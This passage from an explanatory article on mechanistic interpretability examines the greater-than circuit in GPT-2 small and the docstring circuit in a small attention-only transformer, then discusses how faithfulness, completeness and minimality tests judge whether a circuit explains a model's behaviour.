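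The correction is selective, in that the next layer cancels some directions in a layer's output almost completely and strengthens others. Patrawala and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that a layer produces several interpretations and the next one removes those that don't fit the context. At the end of "1,808,202", for example, a layer might produce "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might remove the first two.

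GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models showed no such correction. Patrawala and colleagues think dropout may be the reason, since both designs include it. If so, dropout would prevent this kind of compensation, whereas Wang and colleagues suspected that it caused the kind they saw. Layer-by-layer correction can't explain the backup name movers, because GPT-2 small has the backups without the correction. The correction is also strongest in the first two thirds of a model's layers, while the name movers and their backups are all in the last quarter.

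## The greater-than circuit: one operation spread over many neurons

The indirect-object circuit consists entirely of attention heads, and the study left the MLP layers unexplained. Hanna and colleagues picked a task in which the MLP layers do most of the computation. GPT-2 small reads a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should continue with two digits that make a later year. Any number from 33 to 99 is correct, and this range changes with the start year.

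### Why the years have to split

GPT-2 stores common years, such as 1700 and those of the twentieth century, as single tokens. It splits rarer ones in two, so "1732" becomes "17" and "32". The task depends on this split because the prompt provides the "17" and the model has to complete the year. "1700" never appears in the training text as "17" followed by "00", so training doesn't teach the model to predict "00" here, even if it handles dates well.

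Hanna and colleagues therefore removed every single-token year. They also never used the first or last remaining year of a century as a start year, so that each sentence has at least one right and one wrong answer. The centuries run from the 1100s to the 1700s, and the nouns come from a list of 120 things that can last, including "siege", "friendship" and "unemployment".

With a range of right answers, the logit difference between two tokens is no longer a natural measure. Hanna and colleagues used two others. Let YY be the start year's last two digits and $p_y$ the probability of the two-digit continuation $y$:

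$$\text{probability difference} = \sum_{y>YY} p_y - \sum_{y\le YY} p_y$$

$$\text{cutoff sharpness} = p_{YY+1} - p_{YY-1}$$

On 10,000 sentences, GPT-2 small's probability difference averaged 81.7%, so later years received between 82% and 91% of the probability on average. The second measure, cutoff sharpness, is meant to detect a model that ignores the start year. A model that always answered "99" would get a perfect probability difference, but its cutoff sharpness would be zero for nearly every start year.

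GPT-2's cutoff sharpness was 6.0%. This is sharper than it sounds because the model spreads its probability over many years. It gives higher probability to roughly the first 15 to 20 years after the start, and if 90% were spread evenly over 15 years, each year would get 6%. Hanna and colleagues suspect that the probability drops after that because of how long wars and pilgrimages usually last in the training data.

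### Seven heads and four MLP layers

To make corrupted sentences, the team changed the last two digits of the start year to 01. If the original digits were 32, a component that normally raises the probability of years after 32 will now also raise the probability of 02 through 32, which are wrong answers for the original sentence.

They first path patched all 144 heads and 12 MLP layers along their direct routes to the logits. MLP layers 8 to 11 mattered most, together with head 9.1. The MLP layers still need attention heads to bring them the start year. Patching the routes into each MLP layer, from the last one backwards, gave the rest of the circuit:

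- MLP 11 depends mostly on MLP layers 8, 9 and 10.
- MLP 10 depends mostly on MLP layers 8 and 9.
- MLP 9 depends on MLP 8 and head 9.1.
- MLP 8 depends on heads 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8 and 8.11.

The heads attend from the final "17" to "32". When read with the logit lens, their output ranks "32" above every other token in the vocabulary. "32" would be a wrong prediction because the end year has to be later, but the output gives the MLP layers the year to compare against.

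Earlier results on some of these heads suggest how they find "32". Heads 5.5 and 6.9 are also induction heads in the indirect-object circuit, and this prompt suits induction because "17" has already appeared, followed by "32". Head 5.1, which seems to need a match of at least two tokens, didn't help with the Mary-and-John sentence, but it has a match here because "the year 17" repeats. So at least three of the seven heads may be doing ordinary induction, with the MLP layers changing the prediction from "32" to a larger number.

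To test the circuit as a whole, Hanna and colleagues fed the true start year only through the circuit's paths and fed 01 to the rest of the model. The probability difference was 72.7%, about 89% of the original, and the cutoff sharpness rose slightly, to 8%. In the reverse test, the circuit received 01 and everything else received the true year. The probability difference fell to −36.6%, so the model now gave more probability to years that were too early than to valid ones, as expected if the circuit was promoting the years just after 01 and nothing outside it could correct this.

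*Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) used automatic search to find a different set of heads that works nearly as well as the seven. With all MLP layers left intact, the new set reached a probability difference of 0.761, compared with 0.768 for the original.

Later papers describe the original set differently. That paper and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) both list an eighth head, 6.1. *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* (2026) lists six heads, of which only 9.1 is among these seven. The role of the MLP layers is better established. The pruning paper's own measurements again rank MLP layers 9, 10 and 8 above every attention head in direct contribution to the answer.

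### How the layers divide the work

Hanna and colleagues patched each MLP layer's direct and indirect routes to the answer separately and measured how far performance dropped:

| Layer | What it writes, through the logit lens | Drop from direct route | Drop from indirect routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP 8 | A pattern that follows the start year, without favouring later years | 14% | 39% |
| MLP 9 | Raises later years | 28% | 32% |
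| MLP 10 | Raises later years | 56% | 16% |
| MLP 11 | Raises roughly the first 50 later years | Acts only directly | None |

MLP 8 affects the output mostly through later layers, while MLP 10 affects it mostly directly. MLP 9 does both about equally. MLP 11 has no later layers to influence and seems to add a maximum duration.

Layers 9 and 10 overlap somewhat, since each produces a recognisable greater-than pattern by itself, but the individual neurons inside a layer do not produce that pattern alone.

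### What no neuron can do alone

In distributed computation, the combined outputs of several components perform an operation that no component performs alone. This differs from redundancy, where each component can perform the whole operation and the others are backups.

A neuron in an MLP layer always writes the same vector, scaled up or down by how active the neuron is. For start year $s$, neuron $i$ therefore changes the score of end year $y$ by

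$$a_i(s)\,w_i(y)$$

where $a_i(s)$ is the neuron's activation and $w_i(y)$ is fixed by the weights. A new start year can make this pattern stronger or weaker, but can't move the point where it switches from lowering years to raising them. Greater-than requires exactly that point to move. A sum of neurons can move it, because the start year changes the mix.

Take three neurons, A, B and C, and four possible end years. A is active for every start year, while B and C are active only for one each:

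| | 15 | 25 | 35 | 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A writes (start years 20, 30 and 40) | −2 | −2 | +2 | +2 |
| B writes (start year 20 only) | 0 | +4 | 0 | 0 |
| C writes (start year 40 only) | 0 | 0 | −4 | 0 |
| Sum for start year 20 | −2 | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| Sum for start year 30 | −2 | −2 | +2 | +2 |
| Sum for start year 40 | −2 | −2 | −2 | +2 |

The sums form a correct greater-than table. On its own, A is right for start year 30 but wrong for the other two, because its cutoff stays between 25 and 35. B and C each raise or lower only a single year. None of the three can replace another. Without B, for example, the model would treat 25 as too early for a war that began in 20.

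Three neurons are enough here because there are three start years. In general, an exact table, with one score for all later years and another for all earlier ones, needs about as many neurons as there are start years. The real task has 97 start years, so a few neurons can only approximate such a table.

MLP 10 has 3,072 neurons. Hanna and colleagues patched each neuron's direct route to the logits and found that most made almost no difference. The summed contributions of the ten most important neurons formed a rough greater-than pattern, although none of the ten showed it individually. With the top 100 or 200, the pattern became much sharper, with a clear step just after the start year. They found that the operation was similarly spread over many neurons in the other MLP layers.

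Some of the real neurons resemble the invented ones. The fourth most important neuron raises the scores of later years for every start year. The third contributes nothing for start years between about 10 and 50 and has a distinct pattern for the rest. The tenth lowers the scores of all end years when the start year falls in the last decade or so of the century, when few correct answers remain.

The team obtained these patterns with the logit lens, which ignores the final rescaling of the residual stream. They repeated the analysis with path patching, which includes it, and the patterns differed only in magnitude.

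Ablating components one at a time doesn't distinguish distributed computation from redundancy. Removing a single neuron from MLP 10 usually has no visible effect, but neither does removing a name mover head that has backups. The better test is to keep one component and remove the others in its group. A single name mover still copies the right name, whereas a single neuron applies the same pattern to every start year.

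*Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* reports that removing 30% of neurons at random cut the logit difference between right and wrong years by 85%. If the neurons were interchangeable, the drop should have been smaller, although removing that many probably damages much else besides this circuit.

### Years in order, to little effect

GPT-2 small seems to place years on something like a number line, which would make them easy to compare. Hanna and colleagues plotted the residual stream entering MLP 8 for 97 sentences, one per start year, along the two directions of greatest variation (a method called principal component analysis). The points lay along a curve in order of start year. The output of head 7.10, which is in the circuit, showed the same order, but the output of head 7.8, which is outside the circuit, did not. Much of the order already exists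 in the token vectors for the years, except that 02 to 09 form a separate cluster.

But when the team removed the dimensions found this way, performance barely changed. They then removed the start year from the heads' output using LEACE, a method that erases whatever a linear readout could recover about a quantity. The probability difference fell from 81.7% to 64.7%.

Hanna and colleagues call this only slightly lower, but it is a loss of about a fifth. The erased information probably contributes, but the model keeps most of its ability without it, so the neat curve is poor evidence for how the model makes the comparison. This result may be specific to this task or model, since *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) explains addition in the larger GPT-J by showing that the model represents numbers on a helix.

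### The same circuit on other prompts

Hanna and colleagues next tried prompts whose correct completion is also a larger number. They kept the year-span circuit, ablated all other connections and measured how much of the model's performance remained.

| Prompt | Performance recovered |
|---|---|
| "The war started in the year 17YY and ended in the year 17" | 98.8% |
| The price range of a luxury good, from 17YY to 17 | 88.9% |
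| "1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 17YY, 17" | 67.8% |

For the list of numbers, the model also used MLP 7 and heads 6.1 and 7.11. Adding these to the circuit brought recovery to 90.3%.

Head 7.11 also appears in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (Lan, Torr and Barez, 2023), which had GPT-2 small predict the next item in increasing sequences of numerals, number words or months scattered among other words. The model used heads 4.4, 7.11 and 9.1 and MLP 9 in all three tasks. Head 7.11 carried information about the sequence to the last position, which would explain why the model needs it for a list of years but not for a sentence about a war.

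The model uses head 9.1 and MLP 9 both to predict the next number and to predict any larger number. Lan and colleagues identify 9.1 as a successor head, a head that turns "Monday" into "Tuesday" or "1" into "2". Head 9.1 scored 87% on numerals from 1 to 97.

Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, studied such a head in Pythia-1.4B and found that its weights raise numbers above the successor more than numbers below it. They had explained how the head adds one using features for a number's last digit, but those features don't show this bias, so it must have another source. If head 9.1 has the same bias, that may be why it has a larger direct effect on the greater-than answer than the other heads, since raising 33 and above helps but raising 32 doesn't.

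The greater-than circuit also runs when it shouldn't. Given "The war ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17", GPT-2 small should choose an earlier year, but it chooses a later one. It makes the same mistake with "lasted from the year 7YY BC to the year 7". It uses the greater-than circuit in both cases, and patching the circuit's components with 01 improves the answers.

Even random lists of years activate the greater-than circuit. After a short list, the model mostly predicts a number larger than the last one. This preference fades as the list grows, and at 20 numbers the model predicts larger and smaller numbers equally often.

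On other prompts the model fails without using the circuit. It continues "17YY is smaller than 17" with YY, although the greater-than circuit would have given a correct answer. After "1695, 1697, 1699, 1701, 1703, 17", it doesn't reliably continue the sequence in steps of two.

### Lookup table or arithmetic

In a circuit with this wiring, the MLP layers could compute the comparison from the size of the start year. Or they could use a lookup table, in which "32" activates neurons that promote the years the model has learned to treat as later. The three invented neurons form such a table, since B and C each handle one special case and none of the three represents size.

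Hanna and colleagues place GPT-2 somewhere between memorization and real arithmetic. They treat its failures on "smaller than" and the null result on ordered years as evidence against real arithmetic. But the model can pick out the right number to compare against in a sentence, a price range or a list, which takes more than recalling a fixed string of text.

The reuse across prompts doesn't test the comparison itself, though it looks like the best argument for arithmetic. All three prompts repeat the "17YY … 17" format and take the same two-digit answers, so a single stored table would serve them all. The model does generalise in recognising when to use such a table, but the prompts with "ended" and "started" swapped show that this recognition is crude. A lookup table that different prompts can trigger fits these results better than a general ability to compare numbers.

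### Looking again with smaller units

Individual neurons are awkward units of analysis because the pattern only becomes clear when many of them are added together. Several later studies therefore divided the same circuit into different units.

A transcoder is a substitute for an MLP layer, trained to match the layer's output as closely as possible. It has many more units than the layer, but only a few are active at a time. An interpretable feature typically combines many neurons, so circuits can become intractably large. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) explored transcoders as a remedy for this problem.

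Like a neuron, each transcoder feature scales a fixed output pattern, so it can't move its cutoff. Computing greater-than still requires summing several features.

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applied the approach to the greater-than task, with a substitute for all twelve MLP layers. Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can write to every later layer as well as their own. It had 589,824 features in total. The researchers drew an attribution graph for the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" and then measured how its most influential features behaved for other start years. The features were a mixed lot:

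- One raised end years above about 60, largely regardless of the start year. In ordinary text it was active before the larger years in a passage, including one in Roman numerals.
- One was active only for start years from 6 to 14 and raised end years from about 10 to 30.
- One was active only for start year 11 and raised years around 11.
- One raised even end years after odd start years. In ordinary text it was active before the second half of a contrast, as in "pros and cons".
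- One did the opposite of the task, raising small end years after small start years.

Goodfire found this less clean than the neuron account and said that the narrowest features look like special-case lookups. This is only weak evidence for a lookup table over arithmetic, because the researchers chose the features using a prompt whose start year was 11, so features specific to 11 were bound to be prominent. Averaging over many prompts might have given a tidier set. Some features also behaved differently in ordinary text than on the task, and the researchers couldn't identify why. For example, the feature for start year 11 was active before many numbers under 30.

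The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that tracing influence through a transcoder describes the transcoder rather than the original model, and is useful only as far as the transcoder approximates the model well. Goodfire's approximation reached 59% token accuracy.

In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) approximated a weight matrix $W$ as a product $AB$ of two matrices that are mostly zeros, instead of training a substitute network. Each column of $A$, paired with the matching row of $B$, is a unit that reads from a few dimensions and writes to a few others. In tests on MLP 8, these units reached the same levels of sufficiency and necessity on greater-than as a transcoder's features, with far fewer connections.

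Yan and colleagues then ranked 9,208 such units across GPT-2 small's MLP layers by their contribution to the task, and examined the top two in each of layers 6, 8 and 10. In ordinary text, four of the six responded to numbers, quantities or measurements, and the other two to syntax or names. These responses show that the circuit uses general-purpose number features, but they don't explain how those features set the cutoff between 32 and 33.

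*Beyond Components* (2025) split the attention weights of heads 5.5, 6.9 and 9.1 into separate directions. On the greater-than task, attention in head 6.9 came mainly from a concentrated signal, while in head 9.1 it was spread over several directions.

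## The docstring circuit: one head with several jobs

One attention head in the docstring circuit performs different operations at different positions in the same prompt, whereas many neurons in the greater-than circuit share one operation. Heimersheim and Janiak (2023) traced the docstring circuit in a model with no MLP layers, in *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer*.

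### Three ways to find the next argument

A Python docstring often lists the function's arguments, the inputs that the function takes. In one common style, each argument gets a line beginning with ":param", and the lines follow the order of the function's definition. A prompt in the study's format looks like this:

```
def plot(self, colour, width, title, font, scale, margin):
    """draw one chart

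    :param title: heading text
    :param font: letter style
    :param
```

The model should continue with "scale", which comes after "font" in the definition. The study used random words for the names and descriptions, so the model couldn't predict the answer from which arguments usually go together.

The docstring circuit is in a model with four layers of eight heads each. *Case Study*, a later web page about the circuit, wrongly places it in GPT-2 small, which is much larger. Neel Nanda trained the four-layer model on 22 billion tokens of ordinary text and Python code and released it for interpretability research. Heimersheim and Janiak found the task by looking for code that this model predicted much better than a similar three-layer model did. They attributed the three-layer model's failure to coincidence, since the circuit seems to need only three levels of composition. Three-layer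 models with MLP layers can do the task.

At least three algorithms would give the right answer on an ordinary prompt, which here would be the same function without "colour" and "width". Those two extra arguments make the algorithms disagree:

| Algorithm | Ordinary prompt | With "colour" and "width" added |
|---|---|---|
| Find the last documented argument in the definition and take the next one | scale | scale |
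| Count the ":param" lines and take the argument with that number | scale | title |
| Rule out names that have occurred twice and prefer the earliest of the rest | scale | colour |

Heimersheim and Janiak are fairly certain that the model both follows the order of the definition and counts lines, but they didn't find out why it does both when either method would be enough. They set line counting aside because it seemed less robust. They also set aside the method of ruling out repeated names, and used the harder prompts to study how the model follows the order.

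The model is right about 75% of the time on ordinary prompts and 56% on the harder ones. The 19-point difference doesn't measure how much line counting contributes, because the harder prompts are also longer and odder, and line counting favours a wrong answer in them.

On ordinary prompts, the two algorithms could also hide each other from an ablation, much as redundant heads do.

### Tracing "font" through the layers

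Heimersheim and Janiak measured the logit of the right name minus the highest logit among the wrong argument names. This difference averaged only 0.5 on the harder prompts, which makes the right name about 1.6 times as probable as the most likely wrong one.

They then copied activations from corrupted prompts into clean runs, using batches of 50 prompts. They patched the residual stream at each position to see where the information was, then patched individual heads to see what had moved it. Each of their three corruptions removed a different piece of information:

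| Words replaced at random | Heads that mattered most | Where they write |
|---|---|---|
| "scale" in the definition | 3.0 and 3.6 | The final "param" |
| "title" and "font" in the definition | 1.4, 2.0, then 3.0 and 3.6 | The comma after "font", then "scale", then the final "param" |
| "title" and "font" in the docstring | 1.4 | The final "param" |

When the answer was replaced, the residual stream mattered only at "scale" before layer 3 and only at the final position after it. Heads 3.0 and 3.6 must therefore copy the answer across in layer 3. They are called argument movers because they copy the argument's name, as the name movers in the indirect-object circuit copy a person's name. They attend to all the argument names, but about twice as much to the right one, which fits the small logit difference.

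The second corruption showed how the model marks "scale" as the name that follows "font". Before layer 1, the information about "font" that the model uses is at "font". After layer 1 it is mostly at the comma that follows, and after layer 2 it is at "scale". Replacing "title" made little difference, so the model relies mainly on the last documented argument.

The third corruption showed how the model finds out which argument came last in the docstring. By the end of layer 1, head 1.4 has copied "font" from the docstring to the final "param". The whole circuit works like this:

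1. In the definition, head 1.4 copies "font" to the comma after it.
2. Head 2.0 copies it from the comma to "scale", so that this position now holds both "scale" and a record that "font" came before.
3. At the final "param", head 1.4 attends to the "font" in the docstring and copies it there.
4. Heads 3.0 and 3.6 use the "font" at the final position to find the position in the definition that also holds "font", and copy the name there, "scale".

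Steps 1, 2 and 4 together resemble an induction circuit that skips the comma. Step 3 is ordinary induction. The current token is "param", an earlier "param" was followed by "font", and head 1.4 attends to that "font". This requires a previous-token head in layer 0, probably 0.2, though the authors are less confident about it.

*Case Study* asks whether such a circuit binds variables to their roles or just copies by position. The harder prompts rule out copying by line number. But the circuit needs only the order of the names, and nothing in these steps represents what "font" is for, so "variable binding" seems too strong a term.

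### Head 1.4 changes its behaviour with the context

Head 1.4 seems to act as a previous-token head in step 1, though a fuzzy one, since it attends to the last several tokens and sometimes to the current one. In step 3 it acts as an induction head.

We can't tell from the docstring prompts alone that these are different behaviours. At the comma after "font", an induction head would attend to the token that followed an earlier comma. The word "font" itself follows a comma, so an induction head and a previous-token head would both attend to it.

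Heimersheim and Janiak therefore built short prompts in which the two behaviours differ. Each had a start marker, a chosen token, three different words and the chosen token again. From the last position, a pure induction head would attend to the first of the three words and a pure previous-token head to the third. Head 1.4's behaviour depended on the chosen token:

| Chosen token | Where head 1.4 attends |
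|---|---|
| "param" | Mostly the first word, like an induction head |
| A new line with six spaces | Mostly the first word, like an induction head |
| A comma | The current token and the few before it |
| An equals sign | The same, with less on the current token |
| Most ordinary words, such as "lemon" | Only the start marker |

They interpret attention to the start marker as a sign that the head is inactive. A new line with six spaces plays a similar role to "param" in another docstring style, so the head seems to do induction where a docstring introduces an argument.

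The current token doesn't fully determine the head's behaviour either. When the chosen token was a comma and the third word was replaced with an equals sign, the head behaved like an induction head again. The paper suggests that this helps with default values, as in "size=None, files=", where the token just before the comma is not an argument name. Head 1.4 probably gets this context from earlier heads, but the paper has no explanation for how it switches.

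Later in 2023, researchers followed up by examining the head on 5,000 prompts from the model's training data. These gave about five million rows of attention, each showing how the head distributes its attention from one position. The researchers classified a row if a simple behaviour accounted for at least 95% of it. In the largest group of rows, the head attended to the last few tokens, followed by rows where it was inactive and rows that fitted no category. At new lines with three or seven spaces, about 87% of rows were unclassified. In many of these, the head seemed to attend from one new line to an earlier, more deeply indented one, a behaviour that the docstring study hadn't found.

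They then tested whether three of the behaviours affect predictions. For each one, they built prompts with an obvious next token and, at the position where the behaviour occurs, forced head 1.4 to attend only to the start marker.

| Behaviour | Prompts | Right, intact | Right, ablated | Mean probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 120 | 93% | 25% | 0.28, falling to 0.09 |
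| Attending to a deeper indentation | 50 | 100% | 4% | 0.55, falling to 0.11 |
| Attending to previous tokens | 50 | 100% | 80% | 0.87, falling to 0.40 |

The same ablation at other positions had little effect, so the damage comes from losing one behaviour at one position. The researchers designed these prompts to bring out the behaviours, so the figures don't show how often the model depends on each in ordinary text, but they do show that all three can matter. A researcher who had studied only one of the tasks would have given the head a different name.

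The follow-up suggests that one head does so many things because this saves parameters. With only 32 heads, the model has few to spare, but small size can't be the whole reason if Kissane and colleagues are right that most heads in GPT-2 small, a larger model, also have more than one role.

The label "induction head" can cover different behaviours. Anthropic researchers reported in the Transformer Circuits Thread in 2026 that induction heads in later layers can match on something looser than identical tokens. The usual induction score doesn't capture this because it counts only exact matches.

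### Several jobs in one head, or one job in several heads

When several heads share a job, ablating one can understate its importance because the others compensate, as the name movers and their backups did. Ablation results are also hard to interpret for a head with several jobs, because ablating it at every position removes all of them at once and the drop in score doesn't show which one mattered.

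In the docstring circuit, the argument mover heads 3.0 and 3.6 do the same copying, while head 1.4 does two jobs. At the comma, it helps build the argument movers' keys, and at the final "param" it supplies their query.

Heimersheim and Janiak could separate these jobs because they patched each head at each position. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* tested an automatic search on the same task and also found head 1.4. But to save time, the search treated each head as one node across the whole prompt, so its output alone couldn't show that the head had two jobs.

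### Telling positions apart with the causal mask

Plain induction doesn't fully explain step 3. The final "param" has two earlier matches, one followed by "title" and one by "font". A simple induction head would attend equally to both words, but head 1.4 attends much more to "font", the more recent one.

Head 1.4 seems to make little use of the position vectors that the model receives along with the tokens. Swapping the position vectors of "title" and "font" in the docstring before the head could read them hardly changed its attention. Swapping them for the whole line gave similar results, as did allowing for position information that layer 0 might already have passed on.

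A transformer of this kind can also get position information from the causal mask, which lets a head attend only to the current token and earlier ones. The shares of attention must add up to one, so even a head that scores tokens independently of their position divides its attention among more of them as the text goes on.

Head 0.4 behaves roughly like this. It gives by far the most attention to the start marker, but the marker's share shrinks along the prompt. If the head weights the marker $w$ times as heavily as any other token, the marker's share at position $n$ is

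$$\frac{w}{w + n - 1}$$

With $w = 20$, for example, the share is 0.40 at position 31 and 0.33 at position 41. The head therefore writes a different amount of the marker's value at each position, and a later head can use this to tell which of two positions came first.

To test this, the authors compared head 1.4's attention in four runs: one normal, one with the two words' position vectors swapped, one with head 0.4's attention patterns at those words swapped, and one with both swapped. Swapping head 0.4's patterns reversed the preference, making head 1.4 attend more to "title". Swapping the position vectors barely affected the preference.

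This is good evidence that head 0.4 supplies the order of the two docstring lines, because the intervention changed only that head's attention patterns and reversed the result. The model may still use position vectors elsewhere, and the authors think the previous-token heads could easily do so. Nanda had seen a similar pattern in a model trained without position vectors, where the mask was the only source of order. In the docstring model, head 1.4 uses the mask even though position vectors are available.

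### Eight heads, then eleven

The last two heads on the authors' list are 0.5 and 1.2. Head 0.5 looks like a duplicate-token head, but it mostly rewrites each token's vector into a form that later heads read. Patching its output could change the logit difference by up to 1.1, while forcing it to attend only to the current token lowered the difference by less than 0.1. Head 1.2 slightly reduces the argument movers' attention to names in the docstring, attention that would lead them to copy "font" again.

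To test the whole list, Heimersheim and Janiak replaced every other head's output with its output on a corrupted prompt:

| Heads running normally | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Chance | 17% |
| The authors' eight heads (3.0 and 3.6, 2.0, 1.2 and 1.4, and 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5) | 42% |
| Those eight and 1.0 | 48% |
| Those eight and 0.1, 1.0, 2.3 | 58% |
| All 32 | 56% |
| All except 0.0 and 2.2 | 72% |

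The eight heads provide about 64% of the model's advantage over chance (25 of 39 percentage points). Eleven heads score slightly higher than the full model, but the last row shows that the full model includes heads that make it worse at this task. Head 2.2 resembles the negative heads of GPT-2 small, and the paper doesn't explain head 0.0. A circuit that leaves out both helpful and harmful heads can therefore reach 58% without giving the same answers as the model, so this score doesn't show that the explanation is complete.

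Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, checked this for the eight heads by comparing the circuit's answer with the model's on each of 10,000 prompts. With mean ablation, the circuit's average score almost exactly matched the model's (1.017, where 1 is a perfect match). But the two agreed on only 77.1% of the prompts the model got right and 35.8% of those it got wrong. With resample ablation, the figures were 47.2% and 38.9%.

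The proposed connections between the heads did worse in tests than the list of heads. The original study had no software for testing connections, so *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery*, which Heimersheim co-wrote, tested them later. The full model's average logit difference was 0.48. It fell to −0.62 with the eight heads and all the connections among them, and to −1.6 with only the 37 connections of the proposed circuit. In both tests, a wrong name scored higher on average than the right one.

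Part of that failure may come from the method. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found that the same connections did much better when they used averages instead of activations from corrupted prompts. But scores were lower when they ran the heads only at the circuit's specified positions, which suggests that the eight heads also do important work at other positions.

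Heimersheim and Janiak found that each head they added after the eleventh brought only a small gain. Eleven heads are about a third of the model's heads, and because so many others contribute a little, where the circuit ends depends on how large an effect a researcher is willing to ignore. The four steps still describe the main route the information takes, since each has its own patching result. But they predict the model's accuracy poorly, because it also depends on many small effects for and against the correct answer.

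Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, reached a compatible result. They found no clearly unnecessary connections in the circuit, but it didn't perform like the full model, and the rest of the model still held task-relevant information after the circuit was removed. The test for unnecessary connections was lenient because it compared each connection with random extra ones, which had almost no effect in this model, so even a slightly useful connection would pass.

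### What one kind of prompt can hide

All three corruptions change argument names and leave the rest of the docstring unchanged, so the patching can't reveal heads that handle only the unchanged parts. Head 0.2 marks the word after "param" and head 0.4 supplies position. Both do the same on the clean and corrupted prompts, so the authors had to find them by other means. They warn that more such heads may exist, and that finding them would require prompts that aren't docstrings.

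The 42% result therefore provides almost no evidence about heads 0.2 and 0.4. Replacing their outputs with those from another docstring prompt would barely change the outputs, so the circuit should score about the same whether or not the list includes these heads.

The choice of replacement word can also cause trouble. The authors once replaced "param" with "arg", assuming the words were equivalent, and got confusing results because head 0.2 treats "param" specially.

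Even among docstring prompts, the choice of corrupted prompt matters. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) tested a million pairs of clean and corrupted prompts. Of the ten pairs on which the circuit differed most from the model, seven used the same corrupted prompt, which had an argument called "file". The circuit tended to predict "file" even though it wasn't in the clean prompt, so the word must have come from heads outside the circuit. Those heads can strongly affect the answer, at least for some words.

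The corruptions also leave open why the argument movers don't copy "letter", which follows "font" and a colon in the docstring. The movers might copy it if heads 1.4 and 2.0 carried "font" forward there as they do in the definition. Heimersheim and Janiak suggest that head 1.4 may carry names forward only inside a definition, or that head 1.2 suppresses the wrong match. Their patching can't distinguish these explanations, because copying "letter" would be equally wrong on the clean and corrupted prompts.

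## How to tell whether a circuit explains the behaviour

One good score is weak evidence that a circuit explains a behaviour. The eight-head docstring circuit, for example, can match the model's average score while giving different answers on many individual prompts. Wang and colleagues tested their indirect-object circuit for what they called faithfulness, completeness and minimality. It did well on faithfulness and minimality but failed the hardest version of the completeness test.

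### Three tests, and a model with a spare

Let $M$ be the whole model and $C$ the circuit. Let $F(M)$ be the model's average logit difference, and $F(C)$ the average logit difference after mean-ablating every attention head outside the circuit. Let $K$ be any set of heads in the circuit, and $C \setminus K$ the circuit without them.

- Faithfulness: $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small, so the circuit on its own scores about as well as the model.
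- Completeness: for every $K$, $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ is small, so circuit and model still match after losing the same heads.
- Minimality: for every head $v$ in the circuit, there is some $K$ among the other heads for which $|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$ is large, so losing $v$ makes a difference in at least one situation.

Wang and colleagues explain why the second and third tests are needed using a model that contains two identical chains of heads, $C_1$ and $C_2$, joined by an OR. Suppose either chain alone gives a logit difference of 4, removing both gives 0, and the model also has an idle head, D.

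| Proposed circuit | Circuit and model, intact | Circuit and model, both without $C_1$ | Does every head matter for some $K$? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $C_1$ | 4 and 4 | 0 and 4 | Yes |
| $C_1$ and $C_2$ | 4 and 4 | 4 and 4 | Yes, once the other chain is gone |
| $C_1$, $C_2$ and D | 4 and 4 | 4 and 4 | No, D never matters |

All three proposals are perfectly faithful. But a researcher who had found only $C_1$ would wrongly expect the behaviour to disappear without it. Checking completeness reveals the mistake, because removing $C_1$ leaves nothing in the proposed circuit but leaves $C_2$ in the model.

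The table also shows why minimality has to allow for removing a set $K$ first. In the second proposal, removing one head from $C_1$ does not affect the score while $C_2$ is working, but takes it from 4 to 0 once $C_2$ has been removed.

### How the indirect-object circuit scored

The gap in faithfulness was 0.46 out of 3.56, so the circuit recovered 87% of the model's logit difference.

The circuit's 26 heads form about 67 million sets $K$, far too many to test. Wang and colleagues tried ten random sets and each whole class of heads, and found only small gaps. They then built ten more sets greedily, choosing each head to make the gap as large as possible. These produced gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, and a large gap counts against the circuit. The greedy sets mixed heads from several classes, and the team couldn't interpret them.

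For minimality, Wang and colleagues found a suitable $K$ for every head, usually the rest of its class. Each head then changed the score by at least 1% of the original logit difference, which is a low bar. The backup name movers were the least important heads individually. They had chosen those eight with a 2% threshold that they call arbitrary, and they report that the exact choice makes little difference to the circuit.

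*Interpretability in the Wild* also tested a "naive" circuit with only 13 of the 26 heads, leaving out the backup and negative name movers and the three fuzzy heads. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, so by that test it is at least as good as the full circuit. It did much worse on completeness when $K$ was a random set or a whole class of heads, because the model has backups for the heads removed and the naive circuit doesn't. When $K$ was chosen greedily, the two circuits had similarly large gaps. So the 13 extra heads make the full circuit react more like the model to ordinary ablations, but they don't fix its worst failures.

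| Test | What a pass supports | What a failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | These heads are enough for the model's average score while the others stay at their usual averages | Something outside the circuit matters, or the ablation did damage of its own |
| Completeness | The circuit predicts how the model reacts to the ablations in the test | The circuit and the model rely on different things once some heads are gone |
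| Minimality | Each head can make a difference in some situation | At least one head did nothing in any situation in the test |

One bad set is enough to refute completeness, but no number of good ones proves it. The three tests check which heads belong in the circuit, not what those heads compute, so a circuit could pass all three even if every head's function were mislabelled.

### A stricter version

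Shi and colleagues turned similar criteria into statistical tests and applied them to six circuits. Two were synthetic, meaning researchers had written the algorithm directly into a small transformer's weights, and the other four came from trained models.

- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit and the model are equally likely to score higher.
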